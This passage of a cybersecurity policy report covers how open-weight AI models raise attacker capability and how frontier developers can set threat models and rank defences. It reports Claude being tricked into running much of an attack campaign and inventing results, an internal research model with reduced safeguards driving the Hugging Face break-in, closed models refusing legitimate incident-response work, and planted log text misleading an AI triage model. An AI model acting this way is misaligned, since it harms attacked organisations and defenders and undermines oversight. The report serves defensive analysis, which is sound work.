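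The Chinese firms are an awkward comparison group because they disclosed so few flaws before the launch, an average of 0.6 each per month compared with 29 for the Glasswing companies. Mosk's main measure is the logarithm of 1 + *N*, where *N* is the number of flaws a firm disclosed that month, and it understates growth at firms that disclose few flaws. Going from 29 flaws to 58 raises the measure by 0.68, but going from 1 to 2 raises it by only 0.41. If publicly available AI tools had doubled every firm's disclosures, this method would have wrongly attributed some of the increase to Mythos Preview.

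However, the result remains without that measure. A second method, which uses the counts directly, gives a larger effect of roughly three times as many disclosures as expected. Comparing the Glasswing companies only with 27 named Chinese technology firms, which are bigger than the rest, gives an increase of about 90%.

The share of the increase that came from Mythos Preview itself is less clear. The most direct evidence that the model helped is that flaws credited to the companies' own teams rose from about 4 to 32 per company per month. But this increase accounts for only about a third of the total rise, or two-fifths if flaws with no finder named in the company's own advisory also count as internal. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, and independent researchers had no access to the model. Some outside reports may have come from other Glasswing members, who were also scanning open-source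 software. The 120% is therefore better read as the change at companies with access than as the number of flaws found with Mythos Preview.

#### Disclosure, repair and attacks

According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws rather than find them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers by 22 May and that only 97 (6%) had confirmed patches.

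In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier considers the small number of patches suspicious, criticises Anthropic for withholding details, and disputes that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. An ordinary explanation for the low patch rate is that the programme was only six weeks old, and researchers usually keep new flaws private for about 90 days while developers fix them. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic and six independent security firms checked 1,752 of the serious open-source findings and confirmed more than 90%. That makes a large number of false alarms unlikely, but it doesn't show that another model would have missed the same flaws.

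Mosk found no sign that companies took longer to fix flaws reported through an independent programme. But the finding covers only flaws that companies had fixed and disclosed, so it would miss a backlog of unfixed ones. It also doesn't show whether users installed the fixes.

The number of attacks did not clearly fall either. Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the Glasswing companies' flaws per month within three months of disclosure. The share of flaws exploited fell mainly because the companies disclosed many more. According to Mosk, the extra flaws appear to be ones attackers were not using, and removing them might prevent later attacks, but six months is too short to tell. The counts are also too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

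This evidence also comes almost entirely from before GLM-5.3's release. Mosk's comparison of attack numbers follows flaws published up to May for three months each, so it ends within days of the release of GLM-5.3's weights. It can't show what happens once attackers can download a model that writes complete exploits. Each published fix also gives such attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs, as the Firefox experiment showed, so a developer that installs patches slowly could be worse off after a wave of disclosures.

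### When restrictions hold back defenders

Restrictions meant for attackers delayed defenders when Hugging Face investigated its July 2026 break-in. According to Commey, its team used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. After closed models refused to handle the attack commands and exploit code, the team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which also kept the evidence and affected passwords away from outside companies.

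The Hugging Face case shows that refusals can obstruct a real emergency response, but not how often they do. Hugging Face hasn't named the providers that refused, and nobody has compared how often closed models block this kind of work or how long it takes to get an exception. Hugging Face recommended that providers keep the safeguards on their hosted models and that defenders prepare a private model as a fallback. Commey suggests that providers verify emergency responders in advance and give them temporary access with detailed logging.

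Defenders can also lose access for political reasons. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, including businesses and governments in allied countries. The government later lifted the order, but the episode showed that defenders who rely on one closed model could lose it without warning, whereas a developer can't switch off an open-weight model in this way.

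More than 70 companies defended open weights in a letter that July. The letter is evidence that legitimate demand for these models is broad, but not that their defensive benefits outweigh the help they give attackers. Commey's model can't show whether the benefits are greater either, because nobody has measured most of its inputs.

Restricting the best model to a few large companies also leaves other software less protected, although some of the benefit may spread to it. Mosk found that, after the launch, outside researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' code. They apparently switched to code where they did not have to compete with Mythos Preview.

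### What a developer can credit to its own controls

A developer should not count its access controls as protection against anything attackers can already do with an open-weight model. Drew Dennison of Semgrep, which has access to Mythos, told SC Media that "gating the frontier doesn't touch what's already sitting on a GPU somewhere".

For capabilities stronger than those of open-weight models, the developer can assume that access controls delay attackers, but the length of the delay depends on the attacker. Amateurs are likely to wait longest. Criminal groups may wait until the next open-weight release, unless they can steal or buy an account. State attackers may have their own models or be able to steal someone else's, so it is safest to assume that the controls don't delay them at all. They are also among the attackers most likely to steal model weights, so a developer deciding how well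 to protect its weights shouldn't count on any delay from the controls.

The delay is also useful only for decisions that take effect before it ends. A developer choosing which of two flaws to fix this month can reasonably consider that few criminals yet have a model able to exploit the harder one. It cannot count on that when planning a network redesign that takes a year, because GLM-5.3's weights came out less than six months after Mythos Preview's restricted release.

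Monitoring can detect attacks that use the developer's own models. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the attackers tricked Claude by presenting the work as a test of defences, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Claude's safeguards failed, but Anthropic noticed the activity and stopped it. Developers can also learn from such cases how attackers organise their agents, which helps in defending against attackers who use other models.

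Vetting becomes more important as access programmes grow. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced its single arrangement for selected partners with three tiers of access for security professionals, all of which include its most capable models. Wider access helps defenders who were previously excluded, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal. A developer should therefore assume that its restricted model is hard for attackers to get, but not impossible.

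A head start should count only for flaws that the developer has fixed on the systems it runs. Frontier developers are unusually well placed to find these flaws early, because they have their own strongest models before any customer does and can use them to search their internal code and networks. Public disclosures don't show how thoroughly they do this, since flaws in private systems rarely appear in public databases. Any credit should therefore be based on the developer's own records of what it scanned, what it found and when it installed each fix.

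Limits on customers also don't contain models inside the company. OpenAI's investigation found that an internal research model, running with reduced safeguards, was the main driver of the attack on Hugging Face, according to Commey. No customer had access to that model. A developer that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards therefore has to plan for an attacker already inside its own network, with capabilities above the open-weight floor.

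## What developers' policies and security agencies assume about attackers

Developers writing a threat model have to state how strong each attacker is. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies both refer to a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND.

### RAND's attacker tiers

RAND sorts hacking operations into five categories of operational capacity (OC), which serve as attacker tiers. Each tier has a matching security level (SL) for protecting a developer's model weights.

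| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | None | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One person broadly capable in security | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | SL3 |
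| OC4: standard operations by leading state services | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5 |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop operations in the matching tier, but claims only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" do so.

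To set the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to get closer to a developer's weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for a single operation in each tier. RAND then generally placed each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it blocks.

### How AI assistance unsettles the tiers

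RAND defines its tiers by people, time and money, and the definitions don't mention AI assistance. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC reported in March 2026 that over 18 months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. RAND's experts gave their ratings before most of that progress. A full attempt cost about £65, so even an OC1 budget would pay for about a dozen attempts.

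RAND defines each tier by comparison, so an operation belongs in OC2 if it is about as capable as one competent professional working for several weeks with $10,000. The definitions don't specify which tools that professional has. If the professional works without an AI model, a hobbyist who can use one to reach the same standard has moved up to OC2. SL2 would still stop OC2 operations, but the developer would face more of them. If the professional has the model too, everyone in OC2 is stronger than in 2024, and SL2 may no longer be enough.

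RAND's ratings could also change. RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially over time. It rated eight of the 38 methods as probably infeasible for the three lower tiers but feasible for states. If AI help raised a criminal group's rating on one of them from 1 to 2, RAND's rule would move the matching defence down to SL3, and a developer that had built SL3 from the 2024 list would lack that defence. Methods that rely on previously unknown software flaws are the obvious candidates for such a change, because a language model helps with them much more than with an armed break-in.

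Each rating also covers only one operation. An attacker who makes fifty independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Cheap AI assistance could therefore make an old rating misleading by allowing more attempts, even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed than before.

#### Revisions since 2024

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, and reproduces the 2024 tier definitions with the same headcounts and budgets. Its expert advisers met in May 2025, more than a year before GLM-5.2 came out. They considered several methods feasible even for OC1, including social engineering and the use of exposed passwords, so amateurs had some ways in without AI help.

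Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat a developer's own AI tools as a security risk. A coding assistant with broad access may show employees information they are not authorised to see. At the fourth security level, the researchers would ban assistants that don't run locally.

Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 study, has since warned about AI helping attackers. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* predicts that AI models will make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable. This supports raising the lower tiers, but how far to raise them remains a matter of judgement.

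The top tier needs less adjustment because OC5 attackers already have expertise years ahead of anything public, so a model that anyone can download should add little. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) keeps RAND's description of these attackers and aims for protection against them by 2028 or 2029. Its first version focuses on buildings, hardware and staff, which developers must plan years ahead.

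### Which attackers developers plan for

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) recommends stronger protection as models become more dangerous. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, developers should guard against individuals and small teams, including "opportunistic theft" of the weights. If it could replace rare experts in developing new weapons, they should also stop well-resourced teams, which would probably take security close to RAND's SL4. If it could automate top-level research, the attackers to guard against include groups backed by leading states, and insiders up to the company's chief executive.

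Anthropic again suggests roughly SL4 for that last case. But in RAND's scheme, SL4 is meant to stop a state's standard operations, and stopping its top-priority operations requires SL5. A developer that followed the recommendation might therefore stop a routine attempt by a leading state but still lose its weights if that state made stealing them a top priority.

These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them by itself. Its own plans include maintaining its existing protections and funding ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers. According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's February announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic cited RAND's view that robust protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible".

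Anthropic describes would-be thieves by their funding, staff and state backing, and doesn't mention help from AI. However, its SL4 recommendation for new weapons depends on the capabilities of the "strongest and most plausible threat actors", and those capabilities could include such help. Anthropic also treats AI systems as possible insiders, and plans to use AI to search its development logs for suspicious behaviour by employees and models.

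Anthropic has made additional commitments that apply only when it is confident that relevant rivals are following the same recommendations. It also counts rival developers as possible thieves of its model weights unless a credible safety regime covers them.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in biology or chemistry triggers both security controls and safeguards against misuse.

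*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI may loosen its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections. An open-weight model with safeguards that users can remove might count as such a system if OpenAI judged it high-risk.

In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls because of its own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might reach the Critical level for cyber capability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was restricting network access and permissions across its research systems and preparing a new version of the framework. These changes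 mainly address the risk of a model breaking out, though tighter permissions would also slow an outside attacker who had gained access.

#### Google DeepMind and other developers

Open-weight models call into question an assumption that Google DeepMind comes closest to stating. In its September 2025 framework, quoted in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), Google DeepMind expects attackers with low to medium resources to gain the most from AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It considers them "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" at the level of RAND's OC3, which means they probably could not steal the weights as a criminal syndicate might.

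That judgement was reasonable when the best open-weight models were poor at long attacks. It is weaker if the same people can now download a model that writes exploits and moves through a simulated network. Tests so far don't show that AI makes an amateur equal to ten experienced professionals, but a developer relying on this argument should recheck it after each major open-weight release. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's framework refers to "well-resourced state actors".

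Zhang collected such descriptions from the policies of 12 developers as of April 2026. They vary a great deal in detail:

- Amazon describes a moderately skilled attacker with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking.
- Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing.
- Microsoft mentions a "low-skilled actor" and "a well-resourced and expert actor".
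- OpenAI mentions "professional hackers" and "unilateral actors".

Five of the 12 policies, including Anthropic's, did not describe cyber attackers. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which release open-weight models, have largely not published such descriptions.

Vague descriptions of attackers make tests harder to interpret. An evaluator has to decide whether to count a success within 5 attempts or within 100, and Zhang points out that the right choice depends on the attacker's time and money. If a developer specifies only a "low-skilled" attacker, the evaluator doesn't have enough information to choose.

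Zhang's survey mainly covers people who might misuse a developer's models, so it only partly shows whom developers expect to attack them. None of the descriptions it quotes mentions an attacker getting help from another company's model.

#### What triggers stronger security

Developers usually strengthen security when their own models become more dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original policy as a set of commitments to add protections against misuse and theft if a model passed a capability threshold. This makes sense because a more dangerous model does more harm if somebody steals it.

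An open-weight release can make attackers stronger while a developer's own models stay the same. A policy that responds only to the developer's own models would then require no change in security, even if existing defences had become too weak. Developers could fix this by, for example, also reviewing their defences whenever a new open-weight model passes a chosen cyber test.

### Baseline for release or assumption about attackers

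Developers can use the capability of open-weight models to estimate both a new model's marginal risk (how much it adds to the harm people could already do) and how much help their own attackers have. A better open-weight model lowers the marginal risk and increases the help attackers have.

Suppose a criminal group has a 5% chance of breaking into a certain type of company without AI, 20% with the best open-weight model, and 25% with a developer's new closed model. The new model adds 20 percentage points over no AI but only 5 over the open-weight model, so the developer may decide that lighter safeguards are enough. If the developer's own network is about as well defended as those companies' networks, the group's chance of breaking into it is already 20%. A security team that still plans for 5% underestimates that chance by a factor of four.

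A policy can therefore consider open-weight models when judging a release but ignore them when planning security. For example, the reported OpenAI rule allows OpenAI to change its own requirements in response to a rival's dangerous release, but doesn't require it to assume that its attackers have the rival's system.

Anthropic uses a fixed baseline for new chemical and biological weapons. It asks whether a model could replace scarce experts that a team would need if the team had access only to the best AI models of 2023. Later open-weight releases therefore cannot make a new model seem safer. In the example above, the developer would still count roughly the full 20 points. This baseline would be a poor choice for network security, because real intruders can use the models of 2026.

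The opposite combination is also consistent. A developer could assume that every capable intruder has GLM-5.3 without treating that as a reason to weaken its own safeguards. This is more cautious, but it may mean withholding tools from defenders when attackers already have something similar.

### What security agencies tell defenders to assume

The NCSC's March statement was partly reassuring. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, no public model had completed the simulated attack, and the NCSC considered current AI attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect. Noisy attacks leave many signs, such as repeated failed logins or scans of the whole network.

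A developer shouldn't rely on attacks staying noisy. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about a week after the statement, and an open-weight model completed AISI's simulated network in July. The attacks may also have been noisy partly because the tests gave models no reason to be quiet. An attacker could tell a model to work slowly and avoid scans, and might accept a lower chance of success in return. Noise helps only defenders who are watching for it. The remark is therefore a good reason to invest in detection, but it does little to justify delaying other defences.

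The NCSC warns in its assessment of the period to 2027 that "technical surprise is likely". Its chief executive, Richard Horne, expects frontier AI to make flaws easier, faster and cheaper to find and exploit, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. He thinks the long-term effect could still be positive if software suppliers use the same tools. Futurescot reports that the agency thinks the balance may shift in favour of attackers and wants defenders to use AI agents that can detect and contain break-ins at machine speed.

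The practical advice has changed less than the warnings. According to the trade association techUK, the UK government recommends the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones, including a certification scheme for basic protections and a free early-warning service. *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, calls effective security controls the best defence, but it also suggests that senior leaders ask whether their process for handling software flaws needs to change, since AI may uncover many more of them.

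This advice is aimed at organisations in general, and it fits the attacks seen so far, which have mostly used familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' first two levels consist of security fundamentals and standard industry practice, and are meant to defend against OC1 and OC2 attackers. An ordinary business may reasonably stop near those levels, but a frontier developer also has to expect OC3 and OC4 attackers. The NCSC's advice is to assume that at least some attackers have capable AI, which leaves open how much stronger each tier has become.

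The New Zealand agency also tells organisations to make sure they can detect and contain malicious activity across their networks. A developer can act on this advice before it knows how capable its attackers are, because containment limits the damage from any intruder, whether or not they use AI.

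## Setting the floor in a developer's threat model

To decide which attacks to prevent rather than only contain, a developer needs a written assumption about how much AI help attackers have. An assumption such as "attackers have GLM-5.3" is too coarse, because open-weight models are close to the frontier at some stages of an attack, well behind at others, and untested at one important stage.

### The floor at each stage of an attack

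The evidence is strongest for finding flaws. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026) reviews published reports of AI systems finding, confirming and fixing flaws in real software. It concludes that open-weight models could find and confirm flaws without human help by April 2026, and that by October they did so about as accurately as experts. Accuracy here means the share of reported flaws that are real, so a model could score well and still miss most of the flaws in a program, but an attacker may need only one. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and AI agents did much of the sorting, although two of the researchers checked every result in the final timeline.

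Lbath and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which GLM-5.3 built complete browser-engine exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 14%. The difference is about eight attempts, which is too small to separate the two models. A developer can therefore assume attackers have near-frontier help with exploits if "frontier" means the restricted model of April 2026, but not if it means GPT-6 Astra.

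| Stage | Strongest evidence on open-weight models | What to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | An agent running DeepSeek sorted through thousands of possible targets in Unit 42's case, but chose badly | Attackers can examine every exposed system, repeatedly |
| Finding flaws | Expert-level accuracy on real software, according to Lbath and colleagues | Attackers can find many of the flaws a closed model would find |
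| Writing exploits | GLM-5.3 turned public fixes into exploits for six Firefox releases | A published fix can soon lead to a working exploit |
| Moving through a network | Kimi K3 completed AISI's weakly defended network once in ten attempts; no reported success on a hardened one | Attackers can cross weak networks now, and perhaps hardened ones before a long security project ends |
| Staying undetected | None | The model adds nothing proven, so assume the stealth of the people using it |

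The last row is empty because AISI's simulated networks have no security team to avoid. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC likewise says AISI's results don't show that the newest closed models could evade a capable security team. The results don't rule it out, though. A developer should still assume, as it would have before AI, that an amateur's attack will be easy to detect and a state team's will be hard to detect.

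A developer shouldn't multiply the stages together to estimate the overall chance of success, because attackers can do the work themselves where the model is weak, or skip some stages. Pesoli and colleagues quote Verizon's 2025 figures on how intruders first got in, which show that 22% of breaches began with misused login details, 20% with a software flaw and 16% with phishing. An attacker who buys a password doesn't need an exploit. If a developer plans for attackers who are better at exploits but doesn't strengthen its password security, attackers will probably use passwords instead.

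### What the floor changes for each tier

Zhang describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A downloaded model directly adds to an attacker's skill and knowledge and can replace some staff, but the attacker still has to find the infrastructure and money.

Amateurs and lone professionals, RAND's two lowest tiers, therefore gain mostly skill. Liz Kendall, the UK business secretary, told companies in April 2026 that the most serious attacks had relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals and that this was changing. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* quotes her as saying that AI models were becoming able to do work "that previously required rare expertise". When ranking flaws, a developer can no longer treat the expertise needed to exploit one as a reason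 to delay fixing an exposed system.

Criminal groups already have experts, but only a few, so AI agents mainly help them handle more targets. The need for human checking limits this gain. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Woodward and Rogoyski note, Claude overstated findings and invented results, so the operators had to check them. If people must still do a share *h* of the work, a team can handle at most 1/*h* times as many targets, however fast its agents are. People did roughly 10% to 20% of the tactical work in that campaign, and at that share the limit is five to ten times as many targets. The increase would be smaller if people also had to repair the agents' mistakes.

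State services gain more from models in speed and number of attempts than in skill. They may also become less careful about using up their exploits. Pesoli and colleagues report that in 2024 one broker offered up to $3 million for a way to break into Chrome and $5 million to $7 million for the iPhone. RAND's $10 million budget for a standard state operation would cover about three Chrome exploits, so a service would save them for its best targets. If models make exploits cheaper, the service could use one on a contractor or a junior employee. But those prices are for reliable, exclusive access through unpatched flaws. The roughly $1,000 exploits in the Firefox experiment relied on fixes that were already public, so they aren't evidence that exploits for unpatched flaws have become cheap.

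### The planning rule

The stage table describes today's attackers, and a defence has to work against the attackers who exist when it is finished. If *F*(*t*) is the capability of the best closed models at time *t*, *L* the lag and *B* the build time in months, a defence ordered at time *t* first meets open-weight models with capability

$$F(t + B - L)$$

If *B* is larger than *L*, this is beyond today's frontier. That is true however fast AI is improving, as long as it keeps improving and the lag stays the same.

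To say how far beyond, a developer needs a growth rate, such as AISI's February 2026 estimate that the frontier's cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months. If *d* is the doubling time, open-weight models on the day the defence is ready will have this multiple of today's frontier time horizon:

$$\frac{F(t+B-L)}{F(t)} = 2^{(B-L)/d}$$

The main case below uses AISI's doubling time and its lag of 4 to 7 months. The slow case uses a doubling time of 8 months, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave as an upper bound, and a lag of 10 months. That is the longest lag AISI gives for 2025 models. It is also the top of the range that Lbath and colleagues found across twelve security benchmarks, with a central estimate of 8 months. The build times are only examples.

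| Defence | Time to build | Main case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a patch | Almost none | 0.36 to 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Replacing a login system | 6 months | 0.86 to 1.3 | 0.71 |
| Redesigning weight storage | 12 months | 2.1 to 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Building a secure facility | 24 months | 12 to 19 | 3.4 |

As an illustrative calculation, a patch installed today faces open-weight models with about a third to a half of the frontier's time horizon. A storage redesign ordered today will face models with two to three times that horizon, or slightly more than today's frontier in the slow case.

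A model with three times the horizon can work alone on longer tasks, but it isn't three times as likely to break into a particular company. Haigh's forecast of Astra-level open-weight models during 2027 is more concrete. A developer that orders a year-long redesign in December 2026 should require the new design to withstand attackers who can do what Astra did on AISI's hardened network.

#### Newer estimates of the doubling time

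Other estimates of the doubling time don't change the result much. AISI's estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out any single model. Its analysis of METR's data on software tasks gave 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included, and Kendall's April letter gave four months for frontier cyber capability. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research got 5.7 months for the period since 2024 and 9.8 months for the period since 2019. With doubling times from 4.0 to 5.7 months, the year-long redesign would face between 1.8 and 4 times today's frontier horizon.

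Progress since April may have been faster still. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying in December that there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration would slow down. The statement doesn't include a new doubling time, and AISI's narrow tasks are now too easy to be used to estimate one.

For a particular attacker, *L* should be Commey's substitution time instead of the lag between releases. If a criminal group takes two months to set up a private copy of a new model, *L* for that group is two months longer. An attacker who steals access to a closed model has an *L* of zero, and by the end of the year-long redesign would have almost six times today's frontier horizon.

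#### Why the rule fails over several years

Small differences in the inputs lead to large differences in the estimates over several years. Suppose the secure facility takes two years to build and has to last another three. At the end of those five years, the main case with a four-month lag gives open-weight models a horizon about 3,900 times today's frontier horizon, while the slow case gives 76 times. If today's horizon were eight hours, the higher estimate would correspond to tasks that take a person about 15 working years. Nobody has a test for tasks that long, and a time horizon may not mean much at such lengths. AISI describes its curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

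The lag may not stay constant either. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models cheaper AI systems as following the frontier's path at a slower pace:

$$M(t) = F(\rho t)$$

Here *M* is the cheaper systems' capability, *t* is the time since both started level, and ρ is below 1. The lag is then (1 − ρ)*t*, which grows every year. With ρ at 0.8, a value chosen for illustration, the lag would be 12 months after five years and 24 months after ten. The reason to expect a growing lag is that computing power for training frontier models has grown about fourfold a year, and about threefold of that came from higher spending, which cheaper developers may not be able to match. Open-weight developers have mostly kept pace so far, and AISI found their cyber lag shrinking, so a developer shouldn't count on the lag growing. But the possibility is a good reason not to trust a five-year projection that assumes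 a fixed lag.

For anything longer than about a year, the rule's direction is more useful than its numbers. A developer can't do much about *L*, but it can shorten *B*. At AISI's doubling time, each month cut from a project lowers the attacker capability that the defence faces when first deployed by about 14%, so it makes sense to divide a year-long redesign into parts and deploy each one as soon as it works.

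### Which defences to put first

Most of the defences that follow from this floor are familiar. Haigh acknowledges that his advice to organisations isn't new, but says it is newly urgent. The floor mainly changes the order in which a developer puts defences in place, and rules out some excuses for delay.

#### Faster patching

Help Net Security reports that Haigh wants organisations to fix flaws within hours. Records of past attacks show that weekly patching was too slow even before attackers had strong models. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that attackers have used. Among flaws listed within 90 days of publication, Lbath and colleagues found that the typical gap between publication and listing was two to five days in every year since 2022. Between 24% and 30% of these flaws were listed by the day of publication, so patching after publication comes too late for them.

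It is less clear whether AI has shortened the gap. BCS's *Securing the age of AI* says the time between disclosure and exploitation is already shrinking and predicts that AI will reduce it further. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in CISA's list by 2026. Mandiant's measure, which starts when the patch is released, fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, but most of the drop came before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. The case for patching within hours therefore depends more on what models have done with published fixes in tests than on any recorded change in attacks.

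Developers also have much more to patch. Public records of new flaws rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. No security team can do twice the work by hand in a fraction of the time, so much of the patching has to be automatic. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, silent updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual ones. Automatic updates sometimes break things, so a developer needs quick tests and a way to undo a bad update. In another study, 3% of automatic updates to software components stopped the program from building.

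#### Fewer exposed services

A service that outsiders can't reach doesn't need a patch within hours. Haigh's first recommendation is to remove internet access from systems that don't need it and put the others behind a login system or a corporate VPN, a private connection for staff. He also advises organisations to take old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them, and to assume until then that attackers may already be inside.

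The same approach works within a single machine. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which engineers removed 50% to 85% of the code that attackers could reach in an operating system's kernel by keeping only what the machine needed. For a frontier developer, the obvious candidates for this treatment are the servers that store model weights, because they do a few specific jobs and don't need most of a general-purpose operating system.

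#### Defences that don't depend on attackers lacking skill

Some protections work only because few people can get past them. Unusual internal software is one example, since an outsider has to spend weeks learning how it works. A model that reads code quickly removes much of that protection.

Other protections remove opportunities for attack. Passkeys, which Haigh recommends, replace passwords with a login method that a fake website can't capture and reuse. Programming languages that prevent memory errors remove a whole class of flaws. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 defences and consider the evidence for these languages the strongest. As Google moved new Android code to such languages, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Dividing a system into sealed compartments limits what an attacker gains from any one flaw.

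Weights are also large, which slows theft when outbound data is limited. If a storage system can send out no more than one gigabyte a day, a thief would need about two years to copy a model the size of GLM-5.3, or six months if compression made it four times smaller. Skill at writing exploits would help the thief only if it were enough to compromise the device that enforces the limit, so that device should be simple and separate from the storage system.

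Lbath and colleagues found no study that tested any of the 15 defences against an AI-based attacker, so the grades they gave reflect only how well each defence works in general.

#### Detection built for many cheap attempts

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on AISI's hardened network cost $168. At that price, RAND's opportunistic professional could pay for 59 runs with a $10,000 budget. An open-weight model that matches Astra may cost more or less to run, but a developer should expect attackers to try many times and accept a high failure rate.

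Monitoring works better when it connects the attempts. Suppose it detects 95% of them. If the security team handles each alert separately, about five of every 100 attempts go undetected. If the team can link attempts by the same attacker and block all of them after the first alert, the attacker makes three attempts undetected only about once in 8,000 campaigns. In practice the attacker would go undetected more often, because copies of one model tend to use similar methods, and a monitor that misses one may miss them all. The example still shows why a developer should invest in linking weak signals across machines and accounts.

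The response also has to be quick. After several AI models attacked outside systems during evaluations, the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said that relying on detection after an incident would not be enough. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security vendor Forescout argues that security teams working at human speed will struggle, but warns that a wrong automated response can be as disruptive as an attack. Automated analysis also makes mistakes. In one test that Lbath and colleagues cite, AI sorting of alerts missed at least 40.4% of those caused by attacks, and in another, text planted in a log misled the model reading it.

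A developer can sensibly automate responses that are easy to reverse, such as suspending an account or disconnecting one machine, and leave the rest to people.

#### Using the developer's own models during the lag

If a developer's strongest released model can find a flaw today, open-weight models will probably be able to find it in about *L* months. The developer therefore has about *L* months after each scan of its own code to fix what the model finds, or somewhat longer if it scans with an unreleased model.

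The deadline may be shorter in practice because other people have strong models too. An older estimate put the chance of someone else finding a privately held flaw at about 5.7% a year. In October 2026, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. This is a reason to act on known flaws promptly, though one case doesn't establish a new rate.

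AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three defensive uses for frontier AI: strengthening systems, detecting and investigating attacks, and automating the response. The evidence is best for strengthening systems. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two UK government pilot schemes used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities. New Zealand's NCSC suggests checking code this way before it goes into use, which avoids a race with attackers to find flaws in live systems.

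Developers also have an advantage over outside researchers because they can change the code themselves. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws that outsiders reported to them in bulk, while three software companies that scanned their own code shipped many times more fixes than before.

### What lies above the floor

Some attackers will have more help than any open-weight model can give, and the threat model should list them separately so that nobody mistakes the floor for the worst case.

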